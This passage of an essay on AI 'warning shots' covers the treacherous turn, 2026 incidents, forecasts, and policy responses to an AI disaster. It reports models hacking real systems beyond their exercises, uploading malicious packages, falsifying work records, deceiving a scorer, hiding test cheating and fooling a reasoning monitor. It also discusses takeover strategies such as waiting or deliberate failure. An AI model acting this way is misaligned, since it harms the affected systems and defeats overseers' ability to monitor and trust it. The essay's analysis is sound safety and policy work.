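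Yudkowsky also argued that experts would not see AGI coming. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur told Orville that powered flight was fifty years off. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly.

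The essay is about recognising that AGI is close. Recognising that an accident was serious is a different but related problem, because people judge an accident partly by what they expect to happen next. The 2025 supplement lists AI systems that had lied, attempted blackmail or tried to escape in laboratory tests, and complains that the world mostly dismissed this. The behaviour was rare, the tests were contrived, and perhaps the models were only playing a role.

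Yudkowsky wrote that there would be no fire alarm, "Period". That looks too strong now that employees of AI companies have published their "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which came out in July 2026. Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI publication Transformer, thought the statement's main purpose was to create common knowledge that the American companies might all be willing to stop if the others did. His reaction is among those the blogger Scott Alexander collected in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*. Creating common knowledge is much of what an alarm does in Yudkowsky's account, and the statement required no new proof of danger. People can also agree on an alarm beforehand. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) introduces a framework for monitoring loss-of-control risk and communicating warning shots to policymakers. Yudkowsky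 was still partly right, because the employees' statement did not end the argument over how dangerous AI is.

### Why weaker systems may fail first

The main reply to the case for doubt is that real AI systems have uneven abilities. A model can be excellent at finding security flaws but bad at judging whether anyone is watching, whether it is in a test, or what would happen after a successful break-in. The treacherous turn requires a system to be good at all of these. A system that is good at some and bad at others is likely to make an attempt that fails where people can see it.

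Companies also release AI in steps, and each model is usually somewhat better than the last. The first model capable of a takeover would therefore probably follow others that were almost capable of one, and some of those might have tried. Frequent replacement gives a system a further reason to act early, because a system that will be retrained within months may never get to act if it waits until it is strong enough. But Bostrom's example of deliberate failure suggests that a system could still wait, or even let its developers shut it down, if it expects its successor to share its goals. Whether it would expect this depends on how reliably goals pass from one model to the next.

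Overconfidence could also produce an early failure. Suppose a takeover needs 20 months of secret preparation, and 100 systems independently estimate how long it needs. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of four months. The lowest of the 100 estimates will typically be about 10 months, so the first system to act would be only half prepared. With three systems, the lowest estimate would typically be about 17 months, and the first attempt would be much more dangerous.

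The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that the systems are independent. Thousands of running copies of one model share most of their errors, so they may count as a single system. A cautious system could also add a large margin to its estimate. Developers may also remove the failures that would have served as warnings. According to the 2025 supplement, when a model misbehaves, companies typically retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause. Beth Barnes of METR praised OpenAI for not training its models against their written reasoning, because such training might teach them to hide bad intentions while still acting on them.

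The disagreement therefore depends largely on which abilities AI systems develop first. If they can cause alarming damage before they are good at concealment and at judging their own chances of success, there should be several warnings. If they develop those skills first, there may be no warning from the systems that matter most.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

So far, reckless systems have failed first. In September, Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems. The incidents happened during exercises in which a model has to find information hidden on a target computer. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error in a partner's test environment had left them connected.

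In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers reran the model from various points in the record with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the internet was real hardly changed the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

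Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised its surroundings were real, though in most reruns it carried on. Anthropic faulted the models for pursuing the task recklessly and for biased reasoning that favoured whatever let them continue. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The analysis mainly covers three of the four incidents, because Anthropic found the fourth later and has examined it less closely.

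An accidental internet connection does not fully explain such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

These cases support the reply about uneven abilities. The models were able to break into companies but carelessly left full records of what they did. A patient system with hidden aims would hardly have risked discovery for an exercise.

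Other evidence from 2026 is less reassuring. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic later tested a monitoring system that looked for sabotage and extreme recklessness in the model's written reasoning. It would have missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records of their work. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes an earlier case in which a Claude Mythos model came across the answers to a test, and a tool for reading its internal activity showed it considering how to hide what it had done. Models can already conceal things within a single task, although none of these cases shows one hiding a long-term plan.

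Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This may be real progress, and Anthropic suspects better training explains some of it. But the newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was a simulation, which was true this time, so the company is cautious about applying the result to real systems. The result also fits the reassuring trend in Bostrom's story, in which each new system behaves better than the last.

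### Why these incidents do not settle the question

None of the 2026 incidents tested the treacherous turn directly. That would require a system with aims beyond its task, a chance of achieving them later and enough understanding to wait. Both sides of the debate expected weaker systems to fail visibly, so such failures are weak evidence for either side.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found no other cases as severe as the four. A search like this can find models that break out of an exercise, but it would miss a model that behaved perfectly because it was waiting, since that model would leave nothing unusual to find.

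Alexander makes the same distinction in his July posts. He thinks incidents like the breach will give people "a few extra chances along the way", because many don't accept that a problem is real until it happens. But he expects a real superintelligence to understand this as well as anyone and to avoid giving a suitable warning. He also uses AI policy writer Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as OpenAI's agents did, and a rogue AI that has escaped its servers and is trying to evade human control. Alexander asks whether a smarter version of the same system would have covered its tracks, and how far it would have gone to do so, which can't be determined from the breach.

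Taking comfort from how little harm the breach did would be equally wrong. Alexander thinks the economist Tyler Cowen makes this mistake, and compares it to deciding that a cancer is mild because its first symptom is a cough, or that a hurricane is harmless because its first cloud brings light rain. The comparisons work only if the danger from AI grows, as the danger from cancers and approaching hurricanes usually does. Alexander expects it to grow because AI's abilities have improved steadily for years.

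It is also a mistake to overstate the danger. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research suspected that some of the models in the breach had received no alignment training, which teaches models to act as their developers intend. If he is right, the breach does not show that such training fails. Alexander found this caution useful but noted that OpenAI had confirmed only that it had switched off the filters that block hacking.

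### What forecasters expected

The most detailed forecasts of warning shots date from July 2023, before any of these incidents. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The researchers asked which events would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

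Two small groups then forecast a selection of these. Eight superforecasters, who were sceptical of the danger, put the chance of extinction at 0.25 per cent on average, while eleven experts, who were worried, put it at 16.8 per cent. For each event, they estimated how likely it was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The multipliers in the table show how much people would raise their extinction estimates, on average, if the event happened.

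| Event | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: multiplier | Experts: chance | Experts: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 16% | 13 | 37% | 1.9 |
| By 2030, developers or experts conclude after a costly incident that a leading company's AI was deceptive | 32% | 3.2 | 66% | 1.1 |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |
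| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response does little to reduce the risk | 6% | 23 | Not asked | Not asked |

Only four to eight people answered each question, so one person could change the result. One superforecaster gave the first event a 0.5 per cent chance but would have raised their estimate of the risk of extinction a hundredfold if it happened. On average, the others would not have changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues warn readers not to put much weight on the ratings. The wording of a question can matter as much as the sample size. Yudkowsky cites a survey in which AI researchers expected machines to be able to do every job in 121 years, but every task in 44 years.

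Two of these events may already have happened. After the Hugging Face breach, outside experts concluded that OpenAI's agents had tried to deceive the program scoring them. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted one of the models involved, an internal research prototype. *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter summary of the study, gives the full definition of the power-seeking event, which includes hacking and requires the system to have cost more than $5 million. Whether the breach counts depends on how one reads "costly" and "power-seeking". Even the worried experts gave the power-seeking event only about an even chance of happening by 2050.

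The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction would rise from about 17 to 24 per cent after a power-seeking incident and fall to about 10 per cent without one. This does not mean that the incident itself would make extinction more likely. An incident is evidence that AI is dangerous, which raises the estimate, but it might also lead people to act, which should lower it, and the survey measured the two effects together. A reader of the summary raised this objection and added that the most dangerous systems might be the best at avoiding warning shots. If so, the absence of incidents would be less reassuring than the experts' figures imply.

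The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a newer survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The survey covers an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population, a smaller AI harm event, and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. Separate questions about harm and government action make it easier to tell whether people doubt that a warning will come or doubt that anyone will respond.

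The prediction market *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?* took the opposite approach. At one point it gave an 18 per cent chance that a single event would directly cause more than two major AI companies to turn sharply towards alignment work. This definition includes the response, so a frightening event that companies ignored would not count. It also excludes a gradual change of attitude after several smaller events, which fairly describes much of what happened in September.

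### How much time a response needs

A warning helps only if people can respond while the outcome is still preventable. Suppose a clear warning comes 12 months before the point of no return. Investigators take one month to establish what happened, governments take three months to decide to act and five months to negotiate, and the new rules take two months to come into force. The response is complete after 11 months, one month before the deadline. If the negotiations instead take nine months, about as long as the gap between the Cuban missile crisis and the test ban, the response takes 15 months and comes three months too late.

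The time taken to respond should be counted from when the event happens, even if nobody notices it then. The fourth Anthropic incident took place in January 2026, and the company found it in August. With a seven-month delay, even the 11-month response would finish 18 months after the event.

Nobody knows how much time a warning shot would leave to respond. If it were equally likely to be anything from zero to 24 months, a 15-month response would be in time three times out of eight, and a nine-month response five times out of eight. The time left could also shrink after the warning. If AI began to speed up its own development, a year's progress might take six months, while legislatures and treaty negotiations would probably take as long as before.

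Waiting for a clearer warning also uses up time. Early incidents involve weaker systems and are easier to dismiss. An incident alarming enough to convince nearly everyone would probably involve a stronger system and leave less time to respond. Alexander sees a similar problem with the argument for delaying a slowdown until AI can help more with safety research. Next year's AI will always be more helpful, so by that argument it is always better to wait another year. He expects a slowdown to take a long time to coordinate, so he thinks the work has to start before the slowdown is needed.

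A temporary halt could delay the point of no return. If every leading developer stopped for six months soon after the warning, the 12-month interval would become 18 months, leaving enough time for the 15-month response. Alexander estimates that removing any single company would slow progress by less than 10 per cent, so a halt by one company would add little more than a month.

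## Whether an AI incident would lead to restraint

If an alarming AI incident happened while governments still had time to act, they could restrict AI development, but they could also pay for better defences, punish the company involved or build more powerful AI themselves. Some of the crises since 1957 led to restraint, some to acceleration and some to both.

### Two incidents on a seven-part checklist

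The 2026 LessWrong essay on AI warning shots grades possible incidents on seven criteria: whether they are likely, timely, visceral, sudden, and unexpected, whether people attribute them to AI, and whether they produce backlash. An incident can meet the attribution criterion even if AI was not responsible. The essay also requires an available policy response but does not grade it.

The grades below follow the essay's reasoning about two of its cases.

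| Criterion | AI-assisted pandemic | Cyberattack on critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass | Pass |
| Timely | Uncertain | Pass |
| Visceral | Pass | Pass |
| Sudden | Pass | Uncertain |
| Unexpected | Pass | Uncertain |
| Attributed to AI | Fail | Pass |
| Backlash | Fail | Uncertain |

A pandemic is likely enough to consider as a possible warning shot because AI has already increased the number of people who could develop a dangerous pathogen, and safeguards against misuse are imperfect. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) lists AI among several trends that make a lethal human-made pathogen more likely, although experts disagree about the size of the risk. A new disease would frighten people and surprise most of them. Whether it would lead to timely regulation is less certain, because a severe pandemic could leave governments too busy to regulate AI while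 companies kept developing it.

A pandemic would be a weak warning shot mainly because it would be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still argue about the origin of Covid-19 and have not established where the 1918 influenza began. Even if they proved that someone had engineered a pathogen, they would still have to show that AI had given important help. An AI company might find the evidence in its records, but only if it had kept them, and it might choose not to disclose what it found. Backlash against AI is also unlikely, since researchers would use AI to develop treatments and people would cite the pandemic as a reason to build better AI.

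A cyberattack on infrastructure is likely and could come early, because attackers have disrupted power and fuel supplies without AI, and AI agents have already carried out serious intrusions elsewhere. People would feel the loss of water or electricity directly, but they have heard about such attacks for years and seen them in films. In July 2026 an attack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and nobody has yet confirmed whether AI played a part. The next attack would change many minds only if it did much more damage or showed AI doing something people had thought it could not do.

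Investigators could probably link a cyberattack to AI, since agents work at a recognisable speed and AI companies sometimes detect the misuse themselves. It is harder to predict whether the attack would cause a backlash against AI, because victims would want AI to defend their systems, and if a hostile government had ordered the attack, the public would blame that government. According to the essay, though, severe and repeated disruption might eventually persuade people that AI defences could not keep up.

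These grades depend partly on the essay's aim, an immediate halt to the development of more powerful AI. The essay therefore treats spending on protection as a distraction, whereas someone mainly worried about pandemics would welcome it. Whether an incident counts as "unexpected" also depends on the audience. Specialists had predicted something like the Hugging Face breach, but it surprised officials in Washington.

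### Why alarm may not become restraint

People may not agree on what happened in an AI incident. Holly Elmore, in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, imagines an AI system that controls intensive care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimise cost and suffering. One hospital reports a power cut, another suspects a faulty software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators identify the real cause, most people have lost interest or settled on another explanation. Elmore concludes that people will recognise such an event only if advocates have explained the danger beforehand.

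Responsibility can be unclear even when nobody doubts that AI was involved. *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* (Csernatoni, 2026) points out that an agent's actions may depend on the model, its operators, several companies and public authorities. Investigators also learn only what the AI company chooses to share. Signs of unauthorised communication between agents were visible inside OpenAI from May 2026, but the company did not understand them until a security alert in July.

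Habituation is a slower process. Gwern Branwen, in a passage quoted under Elmore's essay, compares it to the "normalization of deviance" that precedes many industrial accidents. A plane crash or an explosion at a steel plant usually follows several near misses. Because each near miss ends harmlessly, people who have reasons to carry on decide that the danger was exaggerated. People may be getting used to armed robots in the same way. Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines in April 2026, and most coverage outside the region treated such assaults as defence-industry news.

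People may blame an incident on a single company or attacker. In a reply to Nate Soares's *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, predicted that people would call the company's chief executive evil and say that the incident revealed nothing general about AI. The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 took a milder version of this view. They may well have been right that OpenAI was negligent, but suing one company does not restrain the others.

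Some incidents would increase the demand for AI. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might reply that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, they might add that a smarter model would have noticed. Either argument could be correct in a particular case, which would make it harder for advocates of restraint to answer.

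An incident that shows how powerful AI is may make military leaders want more of it. The LessWrong essay reports that an estimated 80,000 American personnel use the Maven Smart System, which applies AI to intelligence and targeting. Image recognition made its targeting ten times faster, and language models later made it a further five times faster. An officer who has seen such gains may conclude from an AI-run attack that the military needs more of the technology, as American politicians concluded from Sputnik that they needed more rockets and scientists.

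Another commenter replied to Soares with a more extreme example, the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in the 1930s that a nuclear weapon might be possible, but the American government took notice only after he had recruited Albert Einstein. The government then responded to the warning by building the bomb as fast as it could, for fear that Germany would build one first.

Economic dependence can prevent restraint even when everyone agrees on what caused an accident. In 1986 the Soviet government kept Chernobyl-type reactors running, although Gorbachev called them dangerous, because so much of its nuclear industry relied on them. A bank or hospital that had replaced staff with an AI system would also find it hard to shut the system down. Slowing down a new technology is much easier than removing one that the economy already uses, so restraint becomes harder as AI spreads.

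### Soares's argument from Covid-19

Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the response to Covid-19 had already shown how governments treat warnings. His example was gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new properties to study it, sometimes making it more infectious or deadly. An accident in such research could start a pandemic, and some people believe one started Covid-19.

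In early 2021 Soares advised people in the effective altruism movement to treat pandemic policy as practice for AI policy. He expected a ban on gain-of-function research to be far easier to achieve than restrictions on AI. Only a few researchers wanted to do the work, public money often paid for it, and a pandemic had just killed millions, whereas AI has a vast industry behind it and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. Yet by October 2022 there was no global ban, and he judged that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". In the EA Forum discussion of his essay, a commenter added that $30 billion for pandemic preparedness had dropped out of President Biden's main spending bill.

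Soares considered two reasons for hope. One was that AI might need only modest help from governments, a view he said he did not really understand. The other was that advisers who took such risks seriously would become more senior over time. He had some sympathy for the second reason but doubted that good advisers have much effect.

The American government has since done part of what he wanted. It announced the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 28 July 2026, about six and a half years after WHO declared Covid-19 an emergency (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The policy bans federal funding for experiments that could have serious consequences for society and are likely to have any of seven results, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. An independent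 body will review borderline proposals. Scientists who fail to report prohibited work can lose access to federal life-science funding for up to five years.

This is a substantial restriction, but it is not the ban Soares had in mind. Stopping privately funded research would require a new law, and other countries can continue their own research. The policy also permits most purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, though it applies once someone proposes to make a dangerous agent.

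Covid-19 was only one reason for the policy. The Obama administration had stopped funding gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014, more than five years before the pandemic, according to Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*. Trump's first administration lifted that ban, but in 2025 Trump ordered the new one. He has long believed that the virus escaped from a Chinese laboratory, although most of the scientific evidence points to a natural origin. The dispute over the cause did not stop him from acting once he had made up his mind. An AI incident might also lead to restrictions before experts agreed on its cause, or even if they never did.

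### Replies to Soares

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied to Soares that Covid-19 was only one example, and that a government can fail at an easy task while succeeding at a harder one. Another commenter suggested that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, because governments had much stronger reasons to want the weapons. But the superpowers shared an interest in stopping their spread and could pressure smaller countries. A third commenter recalled research by the philosopher Anders Sandberg which found that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons and CFCs roughly fit this rule, but AI does not, which supports Soares's pessimism.

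Nuclear crises did push some leaders towards restraint. Khrushchev offered inspections less than two months after the Cuban missile crisis, and a limited test ban followed. Participants in the EA Forum discussion gave other examples of governments acting on a threat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure and dismantle many Soviet weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme, and governments helped to fix the Y2K computer bug before it could do much harm. Rob Bensinger, defending Soares, replied that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so a government would have to perform better than any government has before. If he is right, the response to Covid-19 is also a weak test of how governments would handle AI, since even an excellent response would not have met this standard.

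*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster* (2022), a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer lc, argues that Three Mile Island is a better comparison for an AI disaster than Covid-19. People usually see a pandemic as a natural disaster, whereas a reactor accident gives them an industry to blame. No death has been conclusively linked to Three Mile Island, yet in lc's account the regulation that followed made new American plants uneconomic. Regulators approved no new commercial reactor until 2012. The case supports lc's claim that governments can punish an industry severely over a fairly small accident, but American utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s because of rising costs and weaker demand for electricity. A commenter noted that the backlash left military nuclear programmes almost untouched. By analogy, the public might lose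 access to some AI products while military and laboratory work carried on.

Small incidents can also have a cumulative effect, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did on nuclear plant operators, and as the Hugging Face breach and later disclosures did on AI companies in 2026. A series of incidents can get people used to danger or convince them that it is growing. They are probably more likely to think it is growing when the incidents come close together and get worse, though one summer of AI incidents is not enough to establish this.

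Several people who replied to Soares thought he was focusing on the wrong audience. Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both AI safety researchers, hoped that a warning would influence AI companies more than governments. In a rough estimate, Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot at less than 10 per cent. If one came, he saw an 80 per cent chance that people would move resources into safety and be more cautious, and then a 70 per cent chance that this would be enough. Together, these figures imply a 56 per cent chance of a good outcome if a warning shot occurs.

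The forecaster Eli Lifland was more confident that a warning would come, at 75 per cent, but much less confident that it would help. He gave a 50 per cent chance that advocates would have a good plan, 35 per cent that they would have the influence to carry it out, and 5 per cent that the plan would then prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Multiplying these three figures gives less than 1 per cent. Both men were making quick guesses about slightly different questions. They mainly disagreed about whether more caution and effort can make advanced AI safe, which the history of arms control cannot settle.

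People inside AI companies took steps toward restraint in 2026. The Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* counted 1,370 signatures on the AI employees' statement about pacing, and OpenAI paused some of its training that September. But the employees asked for government help because no company could restrain its rivals, so governments would still need to act.

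### AI's score on the five conditions

Ben Norman's five conditions for an international agreement describe how prepared the world is when a crisis arrives. In late 2026, AI meets none of them fully.

| Condition | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | Partly | Some governments have expert institutes, but no international body has the IAEA's combination of expertise and standing |
| Clear cause | Partly | OpenAI admitted causing the July breach, but other incidents may be harder to trace |
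| Harm across borders | Partly | Attackers have used American models abroad, but no AI incident has badly hurt several countries at once |
| Aligned interests | No | Governments and companies fear that rivals would not slow down |
| Solution ready | Partly | Draft agreements exist, but the tools to check compliance are unfinished |

The most ambitious of these drafts is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. It proposes to halt dangerous advances while preserving access to today's safe applications. A ready-made policy needs supporters in government as well as a published draft.

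AI scores no better than Fukushima on any condition and worse on two, institutions and clear cause. Governments responded to Fukushima with a voluntary plan, and the White House accord of September 2026 was also voluntary. Nine historical cases are too few to base a forecast on this resemblance. Interests can also change faster than institutions, as they did between April and July 1963. An incident that threatened the United States and China equally might change AI's score on interests within weeks.

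### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Kennedy and Khrushchev could order their own governments to stop testing. Restraining AI means restraining private companies, which can lobby, sue or move work abroad. They also control much of the evidence and help define the risks. Csernatoni warns that the companies' calls to slow down could become "performative restraint". Private ownership helps regulators in one way, because a prosecutor can subpoena an AI company far more easily than a Cold War weapons laboratory.

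A nuclear arsenal also earned its owner no money. In the EA Forum discussion, Bensinger quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who contrasted nuclear weapons with a technology that produces gold as it grows more powerful until, at some unpredictable level, it ignites the atmosphere. Yudkowsky thinks AI could be such a technology. If each improvement is profitable and nobody knows which one will be disastrous, every developer has a reason to make the next one.

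Far more groups can work on AI than could build a nuclear bomb. Not every country has uranium, and few could make the equipment to enrich it. Advanced AI chips also depend on a handful of countries, so some people believe a few governments could control AI everywhere for a time. But as software improves, a model that needs an enormous data centre today may need a much smaller one, which would gradually make controlling chips less effective.

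An AI agreement would be difficult to verify. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because distant instruments could not reliably identify them. For AI, inspectors could find a very large data centre, but they would have trouble telling from outside whether it was training a prohibited model or running ordinary services. They could also miss research into better algorithms, which does not require such a large facility. An agreement that covered only what inspectors could easily see might let the most dangerous work continue, just as the test ban let weapons development continue underground.

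### Excessive or badly aimed rules

Some people worry more that governments will overreact. A commenter on Elmore's essay, who puts the risk of extinction at one in ten million over the next ten years, notes that deaths caused by self-driving cars upset people much more than deaths caused by human drivers. He expects this reaction to delay a technology that could save lives, and thinks a global pause on AI would do far more harm than good. His conclusion about a pause depends on his low estimate of the risk, but people react more strongly to deaths caused by self-driving cars whether or not that estimate is right.

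The pathogen policy shows how rules can miss their target. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 would remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the wording is so vague that the policy could prove too strict or too lax. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says the country should invest in safer laboratories instead of risking a ban on useful work. A related system for screening orders of synthetic DNA also leaves a gap because it covers only federally funded science, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

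AI rules written in a hurry could fail in the same ways. One commenter on lc's post warned that Congress might accidentally outlaw promising safety research while encouraging more dangerous work. The commenter added that once a law exists, many researchers may stop thinking about right and wrong and ask only whether they have complied.

Governments can use a crisis to pursue a policy that has little to do with it. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had not carried them out, because some officials already wanted to. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites this example as a reason to hope that politicians might use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence. Opponents of a ban could cite it as a warning.

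Others would rather learn from accidents than stop development. Another commenter on Elmore's essay compares AI to aviation, where investigators study each crash and engineers fix what went wrong. This works for aircraft, according to the supplement, which also describes how NASA engineers traced the probable causes of the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts, and later sent crews to the moon. They could do so because they understood every component of the spacecraft, whereas AI developers understand their models far less well.

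## What to prepare before an AI incident

People who want restraints on AI can prepare proposals before an alarming incident, even though they can't choose when one will happen. Alarm fades within months, often before anyone could write a serious law or treaty, so officials under pressure to act pick from the proposals they already have. An advocate who starts drafting after the incident will lose to someone with a finished text, even if that text is worse or addresses a different problem. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander credits the economist Milton Friedman with the idea that real political change comes only in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes the future.

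The nuclear cases best support the claim that negotiators reuse existing texts after a crisis. In 1963 negotiators returned to a draft from August 1962, and after Chernobyl they reused the IAEA's guidelines. It is less certain that having a finished text gets it adopted, since several senators had AI bills ready in September 2026 and could not pass them.

### Noticing and explaining an incident

A crisis window cannot open until somebody notices the incident. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use, and anyone can modify and run a freely downloadable model without oversight.

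The company with the best evidence of an incident is usually the one that publicity would hurt most. Detection therefore requires sources outside the company's control, such as protected whistleblowers, cloud providers, and victims who can recognise an AI agent in their own systems, as Hugging Face did. These sources also need to know what to look for, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception, so that organisations can agree on a response before models cross a critical threshold.

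People can get used to frequent reports of small incidents. In experiments with climate data, Rachit Dubey and colleagues found that people saw more urgency in a record of whether a lake had frozen each winter than in a temperature curve. Government AI institutes might get a similar effect by publishing a joint report twice a year on whether any model had broken out of a test environment, instead of a stream of separate test results. However, people may react differently to AI incidents than to climate data.

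As Holly Elmore argues, advocates also have to explain the danger before an incident. Researchers who study the news distinguish "episodic" coverage, which treats an event as the fault of one company or model, from "thematic" coverage, which treats it as a sign of a wider problem. Some advocates believe that the first 48 to 72 hours after an incident largely determine which kind of coverage prevails. They therefore want to decide in advance who will write the public explanation, who will brief officials, which policy to ask for and which bad proposals to rebut.

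The July 2026 breach shows the limits of a 72-hour plan. The public did not learn that OpenAI's models were responsible until five days after Hugging Face's announcement, and the reason for the agents' actions became clear only in late August. An advocate who confidently explained the breach in the first three days would probably have been wrong about both.

Under a more cautious plan, advocates would spend the first 72 hours stating what is known, asking the companies involved to preserve their records, and offering officials a briefing. By the end of the first week, they could press for an outside investigation and circulate a short reporting bill. They could leave larger demands until the end of the first month, when investigators might know whether the system had deceived anyone or tried to avoid shutdown. A less careful group could propose something worse in the meantime, so advocates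 would need to have the bill ready on the first day, even if they hold it back.

It's also hard to know whom to brief. Chorev and Predd point out in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) that national security leaders rarely choose their own priorities. President George W. Bush planned to reduce American commitments abroad until the September 11 attacks made him do the opposite. An official who has no interest in AI now may end up in charge of responding to an incident, so advocates need contacts beyond the few politicians who already agree with them.

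### Draft agreements

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) noted that many people wanted international rules on AI but few had tried to write any. It offered a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's November 2025 draft, by Scher and colleagues, is much more detailed. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition and sit on its governing council. Training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, and training one with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would require approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit. Anyone whose chips together are more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have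 to keep them in a monitored facility.

Members would also ban some research into better algorithms, because a limit on computation becomes less effective as developers learn to build more capable AI with less computation. If someone tried to build a superintelligence anyway, members would normally start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb the facilities.

The agreement would start when governments adopted it, not automatically after a particular incident, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will. Their outline of intermediate stages may therefore be more useful than the full agreement if a crisis suddenly creates a chance to act. The first stage is a joint US-Chinese declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next come secure communication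 channels and advance notice of large training runs. Like the 1963 hotline, these steps would be cheap and would not limit what either side could build.

A draft prepared in advance also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a level that took 10²⁴ operations to reach in November 2025 would take about a third as many a year later and a ninth as many after two years. Unless someone keeps revising the draft's computation limits, they will allow much more capable models than the drafters intended.

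In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which is written as a story. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, a series of shocks, such as the discovery of Mythos's hacking abilities, convinces the American government that it is losing control. The president then proposes joint regulation to China, and action by the two countries delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

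Under the deal, both countries control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that the other side can audit. The group estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and calculates that a country secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The two governments keep developing AI under a shared limit on its abilities, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most gifted humans to work on safety.

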